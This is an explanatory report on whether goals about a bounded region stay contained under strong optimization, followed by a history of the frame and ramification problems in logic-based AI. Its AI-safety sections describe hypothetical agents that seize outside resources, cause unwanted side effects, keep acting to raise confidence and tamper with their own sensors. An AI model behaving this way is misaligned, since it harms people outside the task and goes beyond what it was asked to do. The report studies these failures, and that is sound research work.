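# Whether goals about a bounded region of the world can stay bounded under strong optimization

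## What it means for a goal to concern only part of the world

Most goals that people give to machines concern a small part of the world. A thermostat regulates one room, and a sorting program puts one file in order. People who set such goals usually assume that everything else will stay roughly the same. This is a safe assumption with simple machines, since a thermostat can do little except switch a boiler on and off. An artificial agent that can compare many plans and predict their results well has far more ways of reaching the same goal, and some of them affect parts of the world that the goal doesn't cover. Can anyone specify a goal about one part of the world so that a powerful agent pursuing it doesn't change the rest in ways nobody specified?

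The problem is older than the field of AI safety. Researchers who wanted computers to reason in formal logic encountered a version of it in 1969, when they tried to write down what an action leaves unchanged. It came up again in program specification and planning software, and safety researchers have worked on it since about 2012 under headings such as "low impact" and "side effects".

In this report, the *region* of a goal is the part of the world the goal refers to, which may be a stretch of space, a period of time or a handful of variables. An *outcome criterion* is the rule that scores how well an outcome meets the goal. A *fluent*, a term from logic-based AI, is a fact about the world that can change over time, such as "the mill is running".

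### Three meanings of "bounded"

A goal can be bounded by having a *local* criterion, which scores outcomes only on what happens inside the region. Two outcomes that match inside the region then get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. People also call a goal bounded when its score has a ceiling, as with "fill the tank" but not "make as many paperclips as possible". Sometimes they mean that the agent's effects stay inside the region. The person setting the goal usually cares about containing these effects, which neither a local criterion nor a ceiling guarantees.

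Suppose an agent must make sure that the one tank in a pump house is full at noon. Four fluents (facts that can change over time), all true in the morning, describe the world outside: the river level is normal, the mill is running, the cellar is dry and the town's power is on. The agent has three plans. Plan A uses a hand pump, which may be too slow. Plan B opens a sluice, which fills the tank more reliably but lowers the river and so stops the mill. Plan C dams the river and takes the town's electricity for the pumps. The dam stops the mill and backs water up into the cellar.

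| Plan | Chance of a full tank at noon | River normal | Mill running | Cellar dry | Town power on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hand pump | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: sluice | 0.99 | no | no | yes | yes |
| C: dam and town power | 0.9999 | no | no | no | no |

Suppose the criterion gives 1 if the tank is full at noon and 0 otherwise. This criterion is local, and its maximum score is 1. An agent that is unsure how its plans will turn out ranks them by expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Here, a plan's expected score equals P(tank full at noon | plan), the probability shown in the table. The agent takes plan C because its probability is the highest.

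The criterion is exactly as local as its designer intended. A state of the world can be written as a pair (x, y), where x is what is inside the region and y is what is outside. A local criterion is then a function U(x, y) = f(x), which scores only x. But the river feeds the tank, so a plan can raise the chance of a good x by changing y. Locality is a property of a scoring rule, whereas containment depends on the plans available and on the causal connections between the tank and everything else. Containment would follow from locality if the region were causally sealed in both directions, which is hard to find outside a simulation, or if the best plan happened to leave the outside alone, which is a matter of luck.

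Containment does not require a local criterion, either. A criterion that gave 1 only if the tank was full *and* all four outside fluents had their morning values would select the hand pump, even though it depends on every fluent in the example. So the obvious way to keep the effects local is to use a criterion that isn't local. Impact penalties, which subtract from an agent's score in proportion to how much it changes the world, do roughly this. This is easy with four outside fluents, but in the real world we have no ready-made list of the fluents to include.

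### How the strength of the search matters

The agent can choose plan C only if it has found plan C. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Planning algorithms fit this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the search that produced it. In the pump house example, an *optimizer* is a system that searches over plans and takes the one that scores highest on its criterion.

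*Strong optimization*, which is a matter of degree, means searching enough plans, with a good enough model of the world, to find and take even small gains in score. A weak optimizer in the pump house might only ever consider the hand pump. Its behaviour would look contained, and the designer might wrongly attribute this to the goal rather than to the narrow search. A system that knows about dams would behave differently with the same goal. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore little evidence that a goal is safe to give to a strong one.

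A goal with a maximum score can still give a system reason to keep acting after the goal appears to be met. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares 2017), a talk given at Google, illustrates this with the broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron and which floods the workshop. The broom's program scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, so adding water to a full cauldron earns nothing more. But the program maximizes the *expected* score. If it puts the chance of a full cauldron at 99.9 percent and has resources to spare, it can still use them to raise that probability, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

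Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the example stricter. The cauldron now counts as full at 90 percent, and only events before one o'clock matter, so the goal has limits in space and time as well as a ceiling. Even so, a camera could be faulty or a memory corrupt, so an agent that reasons carefully never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the cauldron being full. There can then be an endless series of plans, each taking more effort than the last and each very slightly better by the agent's criterion. Arbital therefore reserves the word "Task" for a bounded goal that an agent can also satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort. The slides for Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* list four limits: space, time, fulfillability and effort.

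This argument assumes that the agent faces little or no penalty for extra effort. With a penalty, the dam soon stops being worthwhile. But penalizing effort doesn't always prevent outside damage, because the plan that takes less work can do more harm. In the pump house, opening a sluice (plan B) takes less work than pumping by hand (plan A), so the penalty favours plan B, and the mill still stops.

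Having the agent accept any plan that is good enough does not solve the problem either. With a threshold of 0.95, all three plans pass, so the rule permits the hand pump but does not prefer it. Arbital acknowledges the same problem with the broom, which could meet its threshold by flooding the whole workshop.

Time limits have a similar weakness. *Can the AI Be Satisfied to the Point Where It Just Leaves Us Alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. It could spend energy making extra sure that the car was red, and then building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. The noon deadline removes the motive for such defences, because the tank's level after noon doesn't count towards the goal, but it also removes any reason to take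 down the dam afterwards.

### Indifference and side effects

A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that is not part of its goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and listing everything the robot might damage may not be feasible.

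"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. An agent is *indifferent* to some part of the world when its score does not depend on that part. If an optimizer is indifferent to the mill, any gain at all is enough to justify stopping it. Going from plan B to plan C leaves the town without electricity or a dry cellar, and adds less than one percentage point of confidence in the tank. The paper warns that such an agent might cause major disruptions for "even a tiny advantage". It also argues that side effects are likely to be bad on average, though not in every case, because the existing state of things may already reflect what people prefer and a disruption tends to move away from it.

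An older thought experiment looks similar but also involves a separate problem. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until the outcome its user specifies occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user specifies that she should be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far away. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

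The specification leaves out both the mother's survival, which was the point of the wish, and the building. The building corresponds to the mill, but nothing in the pump house example corresponds to the mother's survival, because the tank is full as intended. The question about bounded goals is therefore narrower than the general question of how to specify what one wants, and it remains even when the region is described perfectly.

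Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." If this is true of tanks as well as mothers, a goal that mentions only the tank is unsafe, and adding a few clauses won't make it safe. Researchers who study side effects start from the more hopeful guess that "leave everything else about as it was" takes far less to write down than a morality does. Whether they are right depends on what "about as it was" means.

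### How far one must look

*Locality of Goals* (Shimi, 2020) proposes a measure of how local a goal is. The measure uses a model of the world that contains the agent, and the smallest ball centred on the agent that holds enough information to evaluate the goal. The goal's locality is inversely proportional to the ball's radius. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "Maintain the temperature of the room at 23 °C" is less local, and "No death from cancer in the whole world" is much less local. If the model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and the future, so maximizing a robot's twitching over the next second is a more local goal for the robot than maximizing it for all time.

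The measure was meant to predict kinds of failure. Shimi expects a system with a very local goal to tamper with its own input, and a system with a goal about the wider environment to seize useful resources or destroy things the goal doesn't mention. The pump house is a small example of this. If the goal shrinks from "the tank is full" to "the gauge reads full", the agent avoids one kind of failure because it no longer needs the river, but it risks another because it can now succeed by jamming the float.

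A long comment under the post raises several difficulties. First, the radius depends on the state of the world. Keeping a room above 23 degrees stops being a local goal if somebody moves the room across the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a different galaxy. In the worst case the distance has no limit, and the commenter suspects that almost every goal about the environment would end up with a locality of zero. Second, a person who wants to be certain of having eaten an ice cream could inspect everything within reach forever and still not rule out a clever deception. The commenter therefore suggests defining the radius as the distance one must look to be more than, say, 99 percent sure. Third, the radius measures distance rather than size, so a goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as a goal about the entire galaxy.

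These objections are not equally damaging. Scattering a room across galaxies is far-fetched, and a pump house stays in one place. Confusing distance with size is a real defect, but it can be fixed by defining the region as a set of places or variables instead of by a single radius. The objection about certainty is more serious. As in the cauldron problem, an agent whose goal concerns only a tiny region can still have reason to keep checking forever whether it has succeeded.

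The comment also notes in passing that how far people would have to look to see whether the goal is met does not predict how the system will behave. This matters more for containment than the points above. People can check the tank by lifting its lid, but the dam may be a mile upstream. Even with a repaired definition, locality describes where the evidence of success is, and an agent can act far from there.

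### Two ways out of the region

Plan C affects the world outside the pump house in two ways. One is by using the outside as a means, as when the agent takes the town's electricity to run pumps. The better the agent understands the outside world, the more uses it will find for it. Bostrom (2012) stated the general form of this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. From 2008 onward, researchers developed an argument, and eventually a theorem, about why an agent indifferent to part of the world would still use it.

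Stopping the mill, by contrast, does not help the agent fill the tank. The mill stops because a law links it to the river: if the river is low, the mill is stopped. Logicians call such a law a *state constraint*, and they call a change that follows from an action through such a law an *indirect effect*, or ramification. An agent that foresees the effect has no reason to prevent it, since its score is the same either way. Ruling it out requires either putting the mill into the specification or finding a general way to say that whatever the goal does not mention should stay the same. To do the latter, one must work out what opening a sluice changes and what it leaves alone. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues observe that side effects seem related to the frame problem, the old difficulty in logic-based AI of stating what an action does not change without writing out an enormous list.

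## Stating what an action leaves unchanged, 1969 to 1991

The frame problem arose from an attempt to build a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic, search for a course of action that it could prove would achieve its goal, and then carry it out. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) developed a notation for this, the *situation calculus*, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so the program has only some facts about it. A *fluent* is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, such as true or false. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s.

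McCarthy and Hayes's test case was a phone call, in which one person looks up another's number and dials it. They wrote down seven premises, including that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is at home and in the book, and that looking up a number tells the caller what it is. The conclusion that the two people end up talking didn't follow. The premises give the caller a telephone before the lookup, but they don't rule out that the telephone vanishes during the lookup, or that the other person leaves home. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the lookup rule that the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home afterward, a fix they called "quite ad hoc".

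The problem is general because a conclusion follows in classical logic only if it is true in every world that fits the premises. In the pump house example, we can treat each of the three plans as a single action whose effects are certain. The full tank and the four facts about the world outside are five fluents. Suppose the only premise about the hand pump is that the tank is full after somebody uses it. This premise fits worlds where the mill keeps running and worlds where it stops, so a program with only this premise can't prove that pumping by hand leaves the mill running.

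### Counting the frame axioms

The obvious remedy is to write the missing statements down as *frame axioms*. A frame axiom states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, for example "if the mill is running before somebody uses the hand pump, it is running afterwards". McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn frame axioms. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, doubles this to 2mn, because staying true and staying false need separate axioms.

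For the pump house, the limit is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 frame axioms. The designer needs only 12, because the hand pump leaves four fluents unchanged, the sluice leaves two and the dam leaves none. But these actions change an unusually large share of the fluents. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, the limit is 200,000, and if each action changes only five fluents, the designer needs 199,000 axioms.

The designer must also think of every frame axiom, and must recheck every action whenever they add a fluent. Frame axioms have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of the axiom that moving an object doesn't change its colour, which fails if someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. A designer who adds the pot of paint later therefore gets a contradiction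 and has to rewrite the original axiom.

### Listing only the changes

McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching the fluents to a "frame" and describing each action only by the fluents it changes, with all the others presumed unchanged. Assignment in a programming language works like this, since giving one variable a new value leaves the other variables as they were. STRIPS, a planning system from the research institute SRI, used the same convention. Each action comes with a list of the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and the program carries everything else over.

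McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980) call this solution "rather naive". It works if the designer describes a stack of blocks only by which block is *on* which. But if the designer also records which blocks are *above* which, perhaps with several blocks in between, moving a block changes many "above" facts that aren't on the action's list, and the convention treats them all as unchanged. The pump house has the same difficulty. If the sluice's list includes only the tank and the river, the program will predict a running mill beside a river too low to drive it.

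One can treat "on" as the primary relation and recompute "above" from it, but McCarthy doubted that everyday knowledge divides so neatly. For example, if Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, whether Pat's wife, car and clothes went too depends on whether this was a trip or a permanent move.

### Assuming no change unless something shows otherwise

The next idea was to put the assumption into the logic itself, as a rule with exceptions. In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed *default rules*, which license a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, gives the history of the one that Reiter meant for the frame problem:

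R(x, s) : M R(x, f(x, s)) / R(x, f(x, s))

Here f(x, s) is the situation after an action, and M means "it is consistent to assume". If x has property R before the action, and assuming that x still has R afterwards contradicts nothing, one may conclude that it does. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob goes in. The default lets one conclude that Alice is still in the room, and a corresponding default for negative facts lets one conclude that Carol is still outside. The second default doesn't apply to Bob, because assuming he is still outside would contradict the known effect of entering. Reiter didn't try the rule on any worked example, so at the time one could only say that it looked promising.

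McCarthy's alternative was *circumscription*. The designer writes one general axiom saying that a fact that is true before an event is still true afterwards, unless the fact is *abnormal* with respect to that event in that situation. Circumscription then considers only *minimal models*, which are descriptions of the world that satisfy the axioms and whose set of abnormal cases can't lose members without breaking an axiom. A conclusion follows if it is true in all minimal models. According to McCarthy's notes, the only changes in STRIPS are those the designer has stated, whereas the only changes under circumscription are those one can show to occur.

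### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a very small example. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The theory has only four axioms:

- The person is alive at the start.
- After a loading, the gun is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded, shooting kills the person, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
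- Facts that aren't abnormal persist.

Hanks and McDermott found that the theory has two minimal models. In one the person dies, as anyone reading these axioms expects, but in the other the person survives.

| Situation | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
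| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormal case | "alive" during the shot | "loaded" during the wait |

Reasoning forwards in time leads to the expected model. Nothing suggests that waiting unloads a gun, so we assume it doesn't. The gun is then loaded when somebody fires it, and the axioms make the person's death a necessary abnormality. We get the other model by reasoning backwards. Nothing so far requires a death, so we assume the person survives the shot. The gun then can't have been loaded when it was fired, and since it was loaded before the wait, it must have become unloaded during the wait.

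Each model has exactly one abnormal case. A model with none is impossible, because a gun that stays loaded kills the person. Neither set of abnormal cases can shrink, so both models are minimal. A conclusion follows only if it holds in both models, so all we can conclude about the end of the story is that the person is alive or dead.

Minimizing change failed here because an uncaused change early on can prevent an expected change later. The gun can become unloaded without anyone touching it, so firing it does not kill the victim. Circumscription allows this outcome because it compares sets of changes regardless of what caused them.

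One repair was to prefer models in which abnormalities come as late as possible, a criterion that Yoav Shoham named *chronological minimality*. It gives the right answer in the gun story, but Hanks and McDermott pointed out that it might not suit richer cases. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it's reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded. They also complained that the criterion alone now determined the conclusions, and that the circumscription axioms had become "hopefully harmless decorations". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, reports a different diagnosis: the story contains a reason for the person to die and no reason for the gun to unload. On this view, the logic needs to represent causes.

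### Successor state axioms

In many theories, the designer has already written down the causes of change as effect axioms. Around 1990, several researchers, including Schubert in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990), saw that they could generate the frame axioms from the effect axioms if the list of effects was complete. For example, if only two actions can stop a mill and neither has happened, the mill hasn't stopped. Reiter expressed this idea as a single formula in 1991.

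Soutchanski's lecture gives the derivation. For each fluent F, collect every way in which an action can make F true, and call the resulting condition γ⁺. Collect every way in which an action can make F false, and call that condition γ⁻. Then assume that nothing is missing from either collection, which is the *causal completeness assumption*. So if F changes from false to true, γ⁺ must have held, and if F changes from true to false, γ⁻ must have held. Together with the effects themselves, this gives one *successor state axiom* for each fluent:

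F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In Reiter's notation, do(a, s) is the situation after action a is performed in situation s. In words, F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

In the pump house, opening the sluice and building the dam both stop the mill, and no action starts it. With nothing in γ⁺, the axiom for the mill is short:

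running(do(a, s)) ↔ running(s) ∧ a ≠ open_sluice ∧ a ≠ build_dam

Put the hand pump in for a. It is neither the sluice nor the dam, so if the mill was running before, it is running afterwards. This is the conclusion that the program couldn't reach at the beginning, and it now follows in ordinary classical logic. If somebody adds an action that restarts the mill when the river is normal, only the axiom for the mill needs a new clause:

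running(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = restart ∧ river_normal(s)) ∨ (running(s) ∧ a ≠ open_sluice ∧ a ≠ build_dam)

The axioms also give the right answer in the shooting example. Waiting isn't one of the actions that unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded when somebody fires it, and the victim dies. The axioms rule out a second model in which the gun unloads itself.

Reiter's method needs one axiom per fluent, plus one per action stating when the action is possible. The original pump house, with 5 fluents and 3 actions, needs 8 axioms, compared with up to 30 frame axioms. With 1,000 fluents and 100 actions, the method needs 1,100, compared with up to 200,000. These counts omit the axioms stating that differently named actions are different. There are 4,950 such pairs among 100 actions, but a program can write those axioms. The reduction comes from the variable a, which ranges over all actions, so the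 axiom for the mill doesn't have to name unrelated actions. It also depends on each fluent having few causes, which seems to be true in practice.

Reiter called this a simple solution "(sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that it covers actions that happen one at a time, have predictable outcomes and take no time. Brachman and Levesque (2005) add that there can be no hidden or unnamed events. The designer must also have worked out the indirect effects in advance. The axiom for the mill is correct only because somebody traced the link from the sluice through the river to the mill and entered the result by hand.

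Lormand objects that Reiter got rid of a huge number of axioms by adopting "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, such as the assumption that one knows every possible cause of a given effect. Suppose the designer forgets that the dam has the side effect of flooding the cellar. With effect axioms alone, the program can't tell whether the cellar stays dry, but with a successor state axiom it can prove the false conclusion that it does. McCarthy and Hayes had already seen that complete lists are hard to make. They gave seven ways in which their phone call might fail, including a torn page and a broken phone system, and remarked that one could go on adding to them for as long as one wished.

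Tracking unchanged facts also takes computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the problem of *representing* what stays the same, which successor state axioms solve, from the *inferential* frame problem, the work of carrying unchanged facts through a proof. Finding out whether the mill is running after twenty irrelevant actions still means applying its axiom twenty times.

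### How Reiter's default came back

Reiter's 1980 frame default had meanwhile fallen out of favour. Hanks and McDermott had translated the shooting example into default logic and got the same two outcomes, and many people took this as evidence against defaults in general. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested Reiter's default. They had kept McCarthy's abnormality predicate and replaced circumscription with a default that things aren't abnormal.

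The rehabilitation came from programming in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. In Prolog, "not p" succeeds when the attempt to prove p fails. In 1987 researchers noticed that rules that use "not" this way behave like Reiter's defaults. So partial implementations of default logic already existed when Reiter published the idea, but nobody had thought to use them that way.

Writing effects as program rules also removed the backward inference in the shooting example. The implication "if the gun is loaded, the person dies", together with "the person is alive", implies that the gun wasn't loaded. A program rule allows inference only from its condition to its conclusion, so when the effect of shooting is written as a rule, nothing supports the conclusion that the gun wasn't loaded. By the frame default, the gun stays loaded and the person dies, as expected.

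By 2001 a version of the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. Its developers preferred the default to Reiter's newer kind of axiom because flipping one switch had indirect effects throughout the system. With the default, they could state that the switch changed position and let the program derive the other effects.

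### Knowing what is relevant

Philosophers used the name "frame problem" for a broader problem than stating what an action leaves unchanged. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 knows this but fails to infer that the bomb will come out with the battery. The designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. Its bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still listing the irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

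An agent needs a way to consider what matters without first checking everything to see whether it matters. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote the phrase in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* and call Fodor's reading of the frame problem the "loosest and grandest" of all. Most AI programs of the period dealt with the problem by what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates the facts that an action is supposed to change and leaves the others as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the strategy's weakness with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot's records still place it in the cupboard. To know that it had finished updating, the robot would have to know that nothing else had been in the cup.

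The encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", but the logical solutions don't answer Dennett and Fodor. A successor state axiom for the spoon will give the right prediction if its author thought of cups, because the author decided what was relevant when writing it. McDermott and Hayes protested that this was a different problem from the original one, and they have a point, since the solutions were meant to record compactly what stays the same, not to discover what changes. But anyone who wants to know how a plan will affect the rest of the world needs to do both.

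Fodor argued that a machine with limited time needs some way of deciding where to stop looking for consequences. Perhaps it's unfair to expect a machine to find them all, since people miss some too, but he replied that pointing to human limits doesn't provide a way to decide where to stop.

Fodor also objected that whether an action changes a lot or a little depends on the *vocabulary* of the description, meaning the set of fluents its author uses. The default "most things stay the same" relies on most actions leaving most things alone. But if a *fridgeon* is any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is on, then switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. The logic can still handle this, because one short axiom covers all the fridgeons. In the mill example, every pebble in the river could likewise have the property of lying near a running mill. Nobody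 would choose such a fluent, but it's hard to state the principle that excludes it. Anyone who wants a machine to leave the rest of the world "about as it was" will need such a principle, or a vocabulary that somebody has already chosen well.

### Predicting a side effect and avoiding it

By 1991, a designer who could list every fluent and every effect could get compact and correct predictions. For the pump house, eight axioms are enough to predict everything each plan does. But the axiom for the mill only predicts that the mill will stop if somebody opens the sluice, and doesn't count against a plan that opens it.

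The same is true of minimizing change, despite its name. Circumscription is used to choose among descriptions of what would happen if somebody opened the sluice, not to decide whether to open it. A planner that assumes each action changes as little as possible can still pick the action that changes the most.

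## Working out indirect effects, 1987 to 1997

To write the mill's successor state axiom, somebody had to trace the sluice's effect on the mill by hand. Nobody can do this for every action in a large domain. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, starts with somebody flipping a switch, which directly changes only the switch's position. But the switch may turn off a light, and someone in the dark room may walk into a chair, which falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

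Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives a more ordinary example. In a large C program, it is hard to list everything that changes when one pointer gets a new value. But the principle behind all these changes can be stated in one sentence: if two pointers refer to the same memory location, they have the same value.

The *ramification problem* is how to describe each action only by its direct effects and derive the indirect effects from general laws. These laws, called *state constraints*, hold in every possible state. For example, "If the river is low, the mill is stopped" is true whether a sluice, a dam or a drought lowered the river, so a designer can write it once and use it for every action. The problem's name goes back to a 1987 thesis by J. J. Finger, who used "ramifications" for the logical consequences of a planner's goal.

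Without such laws, the descriptions grow very fast. Thielscher imagines a master switch wired into n small circuits, each with its own switch and bulb. Describing the master switch by its complete effects takes a separate rule for every combination of switch positions, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules. Ten circuits require 2,048 rules, and one new law about the wiring could mean rewriting all of them.

### The smallest change that fits the laws

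In *Reasoning about Action I* (1988), Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith proposed a way to use state constraints. Their program describes the world with a list of sentences. When an action makes something true, the program adds that fact and deletes as few other sentences as it can to keep the list consistent. It cannot delete the state constraints.

The method's results depend on which sentences somebody happened to write down. *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett 1988) showed this with a living room that has two air ducts in the floor. If objects block both ducts, the room becomes stuffy. A newspaper is lying on one duct, and a robot puts the television on the other. The method gives two possible outcomes: the room becomes stuffy, or the newspaper flies off its duct. The original list includes the sentence "the room is not stuffy", which is redundant because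 it follows from the positions of the objects. Yet if that sentence is removed, the method predicts only the stuffy room.

Winslett's alternative compares states of the world instead of lists of sentences. A state can follow an action if it meets two conditions:

- The action's direct effects and all the laws are true in it.
- No other state that meets the first condition differs from the old state in only some of the same fluents.

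The second condition compares sets of changes by whether one contains the other, not by how many changes each contains. Moving only the television is a smaller change than moving both the television and the newspaper. Changing the television and the newspaper is neither smaller nor larger than changing the television and the air, because neither set contains the other.

Fangzhen Lin's suitcase example shows what goes wrong. The suitcase has two latches and a spring that opens it as soon as both are up. The first latch is up and the second is down, and then somebody raises the second.

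| Fluent | Before | Expected outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First latch up | yes | yes | no |
| Second latch up | no | yes | yes |
| Suitcase open | no | yes | no |

Each outcome changes the second latch and one other fluent, so neither set of changes contains the other, and both outcomes pass Winslett's test. In the unwanted one, raising the second latch makes the first one drop. This is consistent with the law because "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" is logically equivalent to "if the second latch is up and the suitcase is closed, the first latch is down". The second version can be used to infer the position of a latch one can't see, but it doesn't describe anything the suitcase does.

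The same problem occurs in Winslett's own living-room example. If the television and a bird cage block the two ducts and the robot moves the television to the floor, the test allows six outcomes, and in some of them the cage has moved by itself to the free duct.

### Primary and derived fluents

Winslett noted that ranking the fluents can fix the living room example. If the program keeps objects where they are whenever it can, and lets the air change instead, only the expected outcome is left. In 1990 Vladimir Lifschitz similarly divided fluents into those "in the frame" and those outside it. In his example, two switches control a light, and the switches are primary while the light is derived from them. In the suitcase example, the latches would be primary. The unwanted outcome is then ruled out because it changes two latches, while the expected outcome changes only one.

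This works as long as each fluent is always primary or always derived. Thielscher described a circuit in which one fluent is sometimes primary and sometimes derived. The first switch has two positions. When it is up, it feeds a bulb through the second switch. When it is down, it feeds a relay through the third switch, and the relay pulls the second switch open. At the start, the first switch is down, the second is closed and the third is open.

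Closing the third switch should turn on the relay, which should then open the second switch. But if the first two switches are both primary, an equally small change is for the first switch to move up on its own, so that the relay stays off and the bulb lights. The second switch has to be primary when it controls the bulb and derived when the relay controls it.

A third category would handle this circuit, but the designer would then have to put similar switches into different categories, which requires working out most of the indirect effects first. A bigger circuit might need a fourth category.

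### Writing down what causes what

The unwanted outcomes all come from using a law in the wrong direction. Judea Pearl had pointed out in 1988 that everyday rules go either from cause to effect or from evidence to explanation. In *From C-Believed Propositions to the Causal Calculator*, Lifschitz illustrates the two kinds with "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, the sprinkler was on." Each rule is reasonable by itself, but chaining them leads from rain to the conclusion that somebody turned on the sprinkler.

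Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that constraints about the truth of fluents are too weak to determine indirect effects. Lin added a predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes p to have the truth value v in situation s. The law of the suitcase becomes:

up(L1, s) ∧ up(L2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

The program then assumes that nothing is caused unless the axioms require it, and that fluents without a cause keep their values. Two raised latches cause the suitcase to be open. No axiom gives a cause for a latch to drop, so the first latch stays up. Earlier attempts to minimize causes worked only for actions without indirect effects, and Lifschitz credits Lin with removing that limit.

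In the same year, McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, put the idea into a single equation. They replaced each constraint with a one-way rule, written φ ⇒ ψ, which lets the program infer ψ from φ but never "not φ" from "not ψ". Let S be the old state, E the direct effects of the action and C the set of rules. A new state S′ is possible if

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

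Here L stands for any fluent or its negation, and ⊢_C means "is derivable using the rules in C". Applying these rules to the direct effects and the facts that the old and new states share must yield exactly the new state.

For the suitcase, the only rule is "both latches up ⇒ open", and the direct effect is "second latch up". The expected outcome shares one fact with the old state, that the first latch is up. Adding the direct effect and applying the rule gives "open", which completes the state. The unwanted outcome shares only the fact that the suitcase is closed. That fact and the direct effect don't imply that the first latch is down under the rule, so this outcome doesn't satisfy the equation.

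McCain and Turner also proved that with ordinary two-way constraints in place of rules, the same equation gives exactly Winslett's outcomes, so the two approaches differ only because the rules have a direction. Norman McCain later developed this work into the Causal Calculator, a program that turns causal laws into formulas for a general-purpose logic solver.

### Chains of effects

Thielscher's method works out indirect effects one at a time. Each *causal relationship* has the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", for example "the second latch going up causes the suitcase to open if the first latch is up". The program starts with a record of the action's direct effects. It applies a relationship when ε is on the record and Φ is true, adds ρ to the record, and repeats this until the state satisfies all the laws.

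The record matters when two actions pass through the same intermediate state. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both be closed. Closing either switch should push the other open. In both cases, the calculation passes through a state where both switches are closed, and the program can determine which one must open only from the record of which one just moved.

The designer states the laws and which fluents can directly influence which others, and a program generates the relationships. The ten circuits with a master switch need 40 relationships instead of 2,048 rules. The number stays small if each law connects only a few fluents, which Thielscher expects of most large domains.

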